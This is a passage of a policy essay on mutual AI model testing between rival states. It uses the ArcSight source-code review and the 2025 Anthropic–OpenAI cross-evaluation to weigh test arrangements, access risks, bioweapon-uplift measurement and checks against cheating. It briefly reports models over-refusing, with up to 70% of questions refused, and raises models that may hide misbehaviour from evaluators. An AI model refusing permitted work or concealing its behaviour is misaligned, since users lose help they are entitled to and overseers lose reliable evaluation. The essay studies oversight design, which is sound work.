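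Britain now seems to prefer exclusion to inspection. In August 2026 ministers sought powers to bar suppliers from many critical industries beyond telecoms, sometimes without publicly naming the suppliers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers adapted these powers from those used against Huawei.

### Russia's review of ArcSight

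ArcSight is a security program that collects records from across a computer network and alerts analysts to possible attacks. The Pentagon used it to guard several networks, including one that carries classified information. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed that ArcSight's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), had let a Russian company, Echelon, review the source code in 2016. HPE needed a certificate from FSTEC, a Russian defence agency, to sell the program to Russian state customers.

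Russia's official reason, a reasonable one, was to make sure that American intelligence had not hidden spying tools in the software. But Echelon was an official laboratory of the FSB, the Russian security service that the United States accused of hacking American targets. Former ArcSight employees warned that an attacker who knew of the right flaw could stop the program from detecting an intrusion, so the Pentagon would not notice it.

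HPE held the review at its own research centre outside Russia, supervised it closely and let no code leave the building. Schneier wrote in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians* that the Russians got a copy, but HPE's account contradicts this. Other companies had similar rules. SAP, a German software maker, banned even pencils from its review room, according to Reuters' *Tech firms let Russia probe software widely used by US government* (2018).

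A ban on pencils protects a long program quite well, since nobody can memorise millions of lines, but it does little to protect a single flaw, which an expert can often sum up in a sentence and remember. An executive at Trend Micro, which refused to let Russia review one of its products, told Reuters that it was "incredibly dangerous" to let people see source code for even a minute. Others thought such fears were exaggerated. The EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that code review is an extremely common security practice and no sign of malice. That is true of code review in general, but most reviewers don't also work with a hostile intelligence service.

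Echelon had to report any flaws it found to the Russian government. Its president, Alexey Markov, said that it always told the software's maker first and asked permission before reporting them. FSTEC gave a similar account. If both were telling the truth, a company could start fixing a flaw before Russian officials heard of it, which is better than China's 48-hour reporting rule. HPE could not check whether Echelon reported everything it found. In a 2014 paper, Echelon's directors said that it had found flaws in half of the programs it reviewed. HPE said that the ArcSight review had found no "backdoor vulnerabilities" and declined to give more detail.

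Reuters found no attack that anyone could trace to a Russian review. McAfee, another American security company that had allowed such reviews, likewise said it had no evidence of a resulting security problem, as Fortune (2017) reported. How much this should reassure a host depends on how easily investigators could spot a connection. According to Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), FSTEC reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and carried out 28 more reviews in the following three years. Suppose that each of these 41 reviews led to an attack with probability r, and that investigators would trace such an attack back to the review with probability d. The chance of seeing no known case is then

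P = (1 − rd)⁴¹

If one review in five led to an attack but investigators could trace only a tenth of those attacks, the chance of finding no known case would still be 44%. If they could trace half, the chance would be about 1%. The rate for attacks that exploit software flaws is probably closer to a tenth, because other hackers can find the same flaws on their own. The lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that the reviews were harmless.

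Publicity did more to end the reviews than any proven harm. Symantec had already stopped in 2016 because it thought one of the laboratories was too close to the Russian state. McAfee stopped in 2017, and Micro Focus, the British company that had just bought ArcSight, restricted reviews by governments. HPE had never told the Pentagon agency that maintained the military's networks about the Russian review, and its contract did not require it to. Congress responded with a law that makes suppliers disclose when they have shown their code to foreign governments, but by 2024 the Department of Defense had only proposed the detailed rule for its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*.

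### How far the cases carry over to AI models

Most information about an AI model would not stay secret for as long as nuclear information did. Western spy planes, satellites and seismologists monitored the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk from 1949 to 1989, but researchers could not check the Western findings against the site's own records until those records came out around 2008, according to *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights for today's nuclear monitoring* (2008). A missile design can also stay in service for decades, whereas most AI models go on sale within months of a test, and a rival can then query them remotely.

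The chemical and nuclear inspectors also asked narrow questions. An inspector who learns that a sample contains no nerve agent gains little useful intelligence. Covers and locked cabinets would not help much in a test of a model's hacking ability, because a rival wants the result itself.

The two software cases are closer to AI testing, because the visitors were looking for flaws they could later use. Two large differences remain. Remote AI testing is harder to contain, because the tester can save every answer, whereas HPE could stop Echelon's engineers from carrying anything out of the room. But it can also be easier to monitor. HPE's supervisors could see which page of code a reviewer was reading but not what the reviewer had noticed, while an AI developer that records the whole test can learn of a flaw in someone's software as soon as the tester does and warn the software's maker. This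 protection fails if the tester takes a hint from the model and finishes the search elsewhere.

The motives also differ. HPE and Huawei accepted inspections to win or keep customers, and the two nuclear powers each got to measure the other's test. China has no such leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not sell there. It could offer to let Americans test Chinese models in return, but if the developers release their weights, Americans would get access only a few weeks early.

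## Can tests be arranged so that a rival gains little else?

A host can keep most of an AI model's secrets from a rival's testers, but every restriction makes the test less informative or easier to rig. The table lists five arrangements, starting with those that expose the least about the model.

| Arrangement | What the rival learns about the unreleased model | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
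| The two sides exchange test methods | Nothing directly | Any evidence about the other side's model |
| The rival tests models already on sale | Nothing directly | The chance to stop a dangerous release |
| The host runs the rival's tests | Agreed scores | Follow-up questions |
| A third party runs the tests | An agreed conclusion | Speed, and perhaps expertise |
| The rival's testers question the model on the host's premises | Answers to a limited number of questions | Long tests and rare behaviour |

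### Methods and released models

Rivals have exchanged safety methods before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Much of what the United States and China plan to discuss about testing is also easy to explain without revealing anything about a particular model.

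The drawback is that each government has to trust the results the other reports. A government could run an agreed test carelessly or report a score that its model never got. It could also recommend a method that it knows will miss certain dangers.

If the rival tests only models that are already on sale, it gets no lead time, because any customer can do the same. Testing after release can still be useful, because the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But the testers would normally see only the version with full safeguards, which hides some of the danger.

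The host could cheat by quietly connecting the testers' account to a more cautious version of the model. The testers could check for this by sending the same questions from ordinary accounts that the host can't identify. The testers could also cheat by collecting the model's answers to train their own country's models. Chinese companies already do this through resellers, so an official test would add little.

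### What competing companies have accepted

*Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how, in the summer of 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI used Anthropic's public interface, and its researchers could also read some of Claude's reasoning, which they quoted in the report.

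The tests found weaknesses in both companies' models. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were too willing to help with misuse in simulated scenarios, including some about biological weapons. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, though both companies said this was unrelated to the tests.

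In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 summarised the draft terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have had remote access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

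The companies dropped the plan after the lawyers had started on the contracts, for reasons that remain unknown. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests two possible reasons. A competitor could use the answers for distillation, and if a company released a model after a competitor's written warning, there would be proof that it had known of the danger. Both are plausible, but Ehsan offers no evidence that either ended the talks.

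The two companies are American and could sue each other in the same courts, yet they left unreleased models out of the draft. An American developer would probably want limits at least as strict for testers from the Chinese government. But the companies were negotiating voluntarily, and each had customers to lose. Ehsan points out that a rule imposed on every company would remove the disadvantage of going first. An agreement between governments could do the same, and could also protect developers from lawsuits over what the testers found.

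### When someone else runs the test

A rival that wants evidence about an unreleased model could send its questions to the host and let the host's staff run them. The rival would get no answers to train on and no dangerous instructions. If the host reported the result as one of four grades, it would reveal at most two bits of information. But even one bit can be valuable if it reveals whether the model can break into a particular bank, so the host should refuse any test that names a real target.

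Testers who can't see a model's answers can't follow up on strange ones. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it tested Anthropic's Claude models by replaying conversations that people had devised to trick OpenAI's own models. The Claude models resisted well, but OpenAI warned that they might have other weaknesses that those conversations did not probe. A fixed list of questions from Beijing would have the same limitation. The host's staff would also have little reason to work hard at drawing out the model's most dangerous capabilities.

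The host could also lie about the score. A third party would make this harder by taking the questions from the tester, running them on the host's model and telling the two governments only what they had agreed to share. If it ran the model on sealed hardware, it could prevent the host from seeing the questions and anyone else, including itself, from seeing the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend this kind of hardware, called secure enclaves, for protecting weights during outside evaluations.

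A third party that both governments trust would be hard to find. Six American companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Beijing would have little reason to trust auditors chosen and paid by American companies.

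Developers may also try to influence what the auditors write. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* reports, drawing on Reuters, that both companies tried to control what independent evaluators could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protection for confidential information. Some control over publication is reasonable, but a developer could use it to remove embarrassing results as well as trade secrets. The two governments would need to agree beforehand that the host could remove details but not change the conclusion.

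An international body with its own staff, like the one that inspects chemical plants, would be more credible. But it would have to recruit people who are good at testing frontier models, and most of them work for the companies or governments involved. Either government could also try to plant someone on the body's staff, as the CIA did with the inspectors in Iraq.

### Testing on the host's premises

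In the most revealing of the five arrangements, the rival's testers work in a room at the host's premises. They type questions into the host's computer and may not bring in devices or take out copies. A supervisor blocks questions outside the agreed topics. The testers stay away from the engineers who trained the model.

A limit of 2,000 questions, for example, would give a rival far too few answers for useful distillation, especially if nobody can take them away. But an expert could still memorise a software flaw or a way round the safeguards. The host would also need a supervisor who knows the subject well enough to spot a real target disguised as an exercise.

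A limit on questions especially restricts tests of AI agents. An agent that exchanges 100 messages with the model on each attempt at a task would use up an allowance of 2,000 messages in 20 attempts. The host could set a separate limit for agents, and let testers watch an agent work but not save a record that their country's companies could train on.

### The access–risk matrix

The two sets of ratings for copying and rebuilding a model come from Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix, which rates eight kinds of access for each of eight kinds of risk. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it helps only a little or indirectly. This table gives the ratings for four of the other risks.

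| What the tester can use | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Using the model for harm | Access continuing after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Not rated | High | Medium | Medium |
| Weights and other internals, to read | Not rated | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Weights and safeguards, to change | High | High | High | High |
| System settings | Low | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
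| Training data and methods | Medium | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Evaluation data and results | Low | Medium | Low | Not rated |
| Tools and connections | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The remaining two columns cover accidental leaks and stolen passwords. Supervised questioning belongs in the first row, whose only high rating is for getting round safeguards. The host can reduce that risk by fixing any weakness the testers find before releasing the model, provided it sees everything they typed.

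Hurel and colleagues designed the matrix for independent evaluators and left out government regulators. They list state-sponsored groups among the main attackers for every risk except accidental leaks. If the tester serves a rival state, the host is giving access to the kind of attacker the matrix is meant to keep out. Stolen passwords then matter less, because the rival already has a legitimate password. Harmful use probably deserves a higher rating than medium, since the testers' government has professional hackers who could use what the testers learn.

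The recommended precautions also offer less protection when the tester is a foreign government. Hurel and colleagues sort them into technical, procedural and contractual measures. They make developers responsible for all the technical measures, such as sealed hardware and passwords that expire automatically. These work whoever the tester is. The contractual measures, which are always a joint responsibility, include promises to destroy data, not to collect answers for distillation, and to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within an agreed number of hours. Such promises bind a small evaluation company far better than a foreign government, so the host should plan the test as if the testers might break them all.

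### An example: biological weapons

Suppose that China wants to know whether an unreleased American model could help someone make a biological weapon. It needs to learn how much the model improves a person's chance of success, compared with what the same person could do with a search engine and the models already on sale. Testers call this difference uplift:

U = P(success with the new model) − P(success without it)

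China also needs to know how reliable the estimate is, and whether the safeguards that customers will get bring the uplift close to zero. It doesn't need the model's answers or reasoning, or any information about how the developer trained the model. It doesn't even need to know which steps of the work the model helped with, though the developer needs to know this to fix the problem.

Testers can measure this without making anything dangerous by having volunteers with little training attempt laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, half of them with the model's help and half without. If 45% of those with the model succeed and 30% of those without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 21 points, so the true uplift could be zero. With 200 in each group, it would be about nine points, enough to show that the model helps. A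 good test might therefore need 400 volunteers and weeks of laboratory time, which would be impossible in a short visit to the developer's offices.

A written test is much faster, although it measures what the model knows and not whether a beginner could use that knowledge. It can also reveal what the tester knows. A textbook question gives away almost nothing, but if Chinese testers asked about an unpublished way such work goes wrong, the Americans would learn that Chinese scientists knew about it. That knowledge might come from legal research on defending against biological weapons, but American analysts might suspect a forbidden weapons programme. Many questions about a single disease could also suggest that China feared an attack with it or lacked a good vaccine.

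Grading can also expose sensitive information. If the host grades the answers, the tester has to hand over its list of correct ones, which reveals even more than the questions. If the tester grades them, the host has to hand over whatever dangerous information the model produced. A third party avoids both problems by taking the correct answers from the tester and the model's answers from the host. A third party is therefore most useful for the subject with the most sensitive questions.

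The third party could test a version with reduced safeguards first, then the version meant for customers. It would give the developer the details but tell China only whether the uplift was above an agreed level, below it or too uncertain to judge. The host could still cheat by supplying a weaker model, and China could cheat by leaving out its best questions to protect its secrets. But China itself would suffer from the poorer test, so it has a reason to include those questions.

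The risk of leaking security secrets is a strong objection to sharing a test's questions, but a weaker one to sharing its result. A government with trained biologists gains little from learning that a model helps beginners, and both countries would suffer if a beginner started an epidemic. Results showing how much the model helps experts would be more dangerous to share, because they could interest a state weapons programme.

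### What the host learns from the testers

When testers question a model on the host's computers, the host can record every word and see which subjects they ask about first and which surprising answers they follow up. It can also compare their techniques with its own. If the testers need two days to get a result that the developer's staff got in an hour, they are probably less skilled. If they do better, the developer can copy their methods.

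When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, OpenAI noted that some of the tests covered unusual subjects, such as whistleblowing, and said that these scenarios helped to check its models in less conventional situations. The companies had agreed to publish their findings, so neither was spying on the other, but a government would learn about a rival's priorities in much the same way, by seeing which tests the rival ran.

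The testers' questions may be ambiguous to the host, since a question about software for power stations could serve defence or attack. Testers can also mix in questions they don't care about, though one decoy for every real question would halve the number of real questions in a test of the same length.

The host could agree to record less. According to Axios, Anthropic has introduced a system that lets it monitor companies' use of its models for safety without storing their data. A similar system might let the host watch for forbidden questions without keeping the permitted ones. The testers would have to trust that the system worked as described, and the host would lose records from which it could learn what they had found.

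In an ordinary test, the host might gain more than the tester. The tester learns scores that will probably be public within weeks, while the host learns about the tester's methods and priorities, which may not change for years. But if the tester leaves with a valuable clue to the model's training, knowing which questions the tester asked doesn't undo that loss. Logging the test helps the host directly only when it can act on what it finds, for example by getting a software flaw fixed or blocking a new way around the safeguards.

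The host could further reduce what the testers gain by supplying a weakened model. To detect this, the testers could include 20 questions that good public models answer correctly 95% of the time. Suppose a weakened model answers only 60% of them correctly. If the testers flag any model that gets 15 or fewer right, they will catch about 95% of such weakened models and wrongly suspect an honest host about once in 390 tests.

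A clever host would instead supply its previous model, which would easily pass this check. The testers could discover the deception only after the release, by asking the public version the same questions and getting much better answers. Even then, the host could say that it had improved the model in the meantime. But it would be taking a considerable risk, because the rival might end the arrangement or do the same when its own models were tested. The deception would also defeat the purpose of the test, since no outsider would have looked for dangers in the model that people were going to use.

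### Whether a limited test can reassure anyone

A test safe enough to share with a rival is often too shallow to reassure it. For example, if a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, testers who are allowed 2,000 attempts have an 82% chance of never seeing it. Hurel and colleagues add that people who can only question a model may mistake the reasons for its behaviour, because they don't know how it was designed.

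Even deeper tests leave some questions unanswered. After the 2025 tests, Anthropic's researchers wrote that the science of evaluating alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, was "new and far from mature", according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. A shared test could do little to show whether a model hides its misbehaviour, because no host would give a rival the deep access that METR wants for finding that out.

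A shallow test can still find a danger, even if it cannot show that there are none. The 2025 tests used only released models and were not meant to estimate how likely real harm was, yet they found faults that both companies had reason to fix. A rival that found a serious danger with similar tests could warn the host before release.

A small test can also check a larger one. Suppose the host's own government tests a model thoroughly and gives the rival a list of 500 results, without the model's answers. The rival picks 30 at random, and its testers watch the host run those tests again. If the host had falsified 50 of the 500, there is about a 96% chance that the 30 would include at least one of them. The testers would have to allow for some variation between runs, and for the possibility that the host had swapped the model. They would see the answers to only 30 questions, but would have good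 evidence about whether the host had reported all 500 results honestly.

This would not show that the host had chosen the right 500 tests. The two governments could settle that beforehand by exchanging methods.
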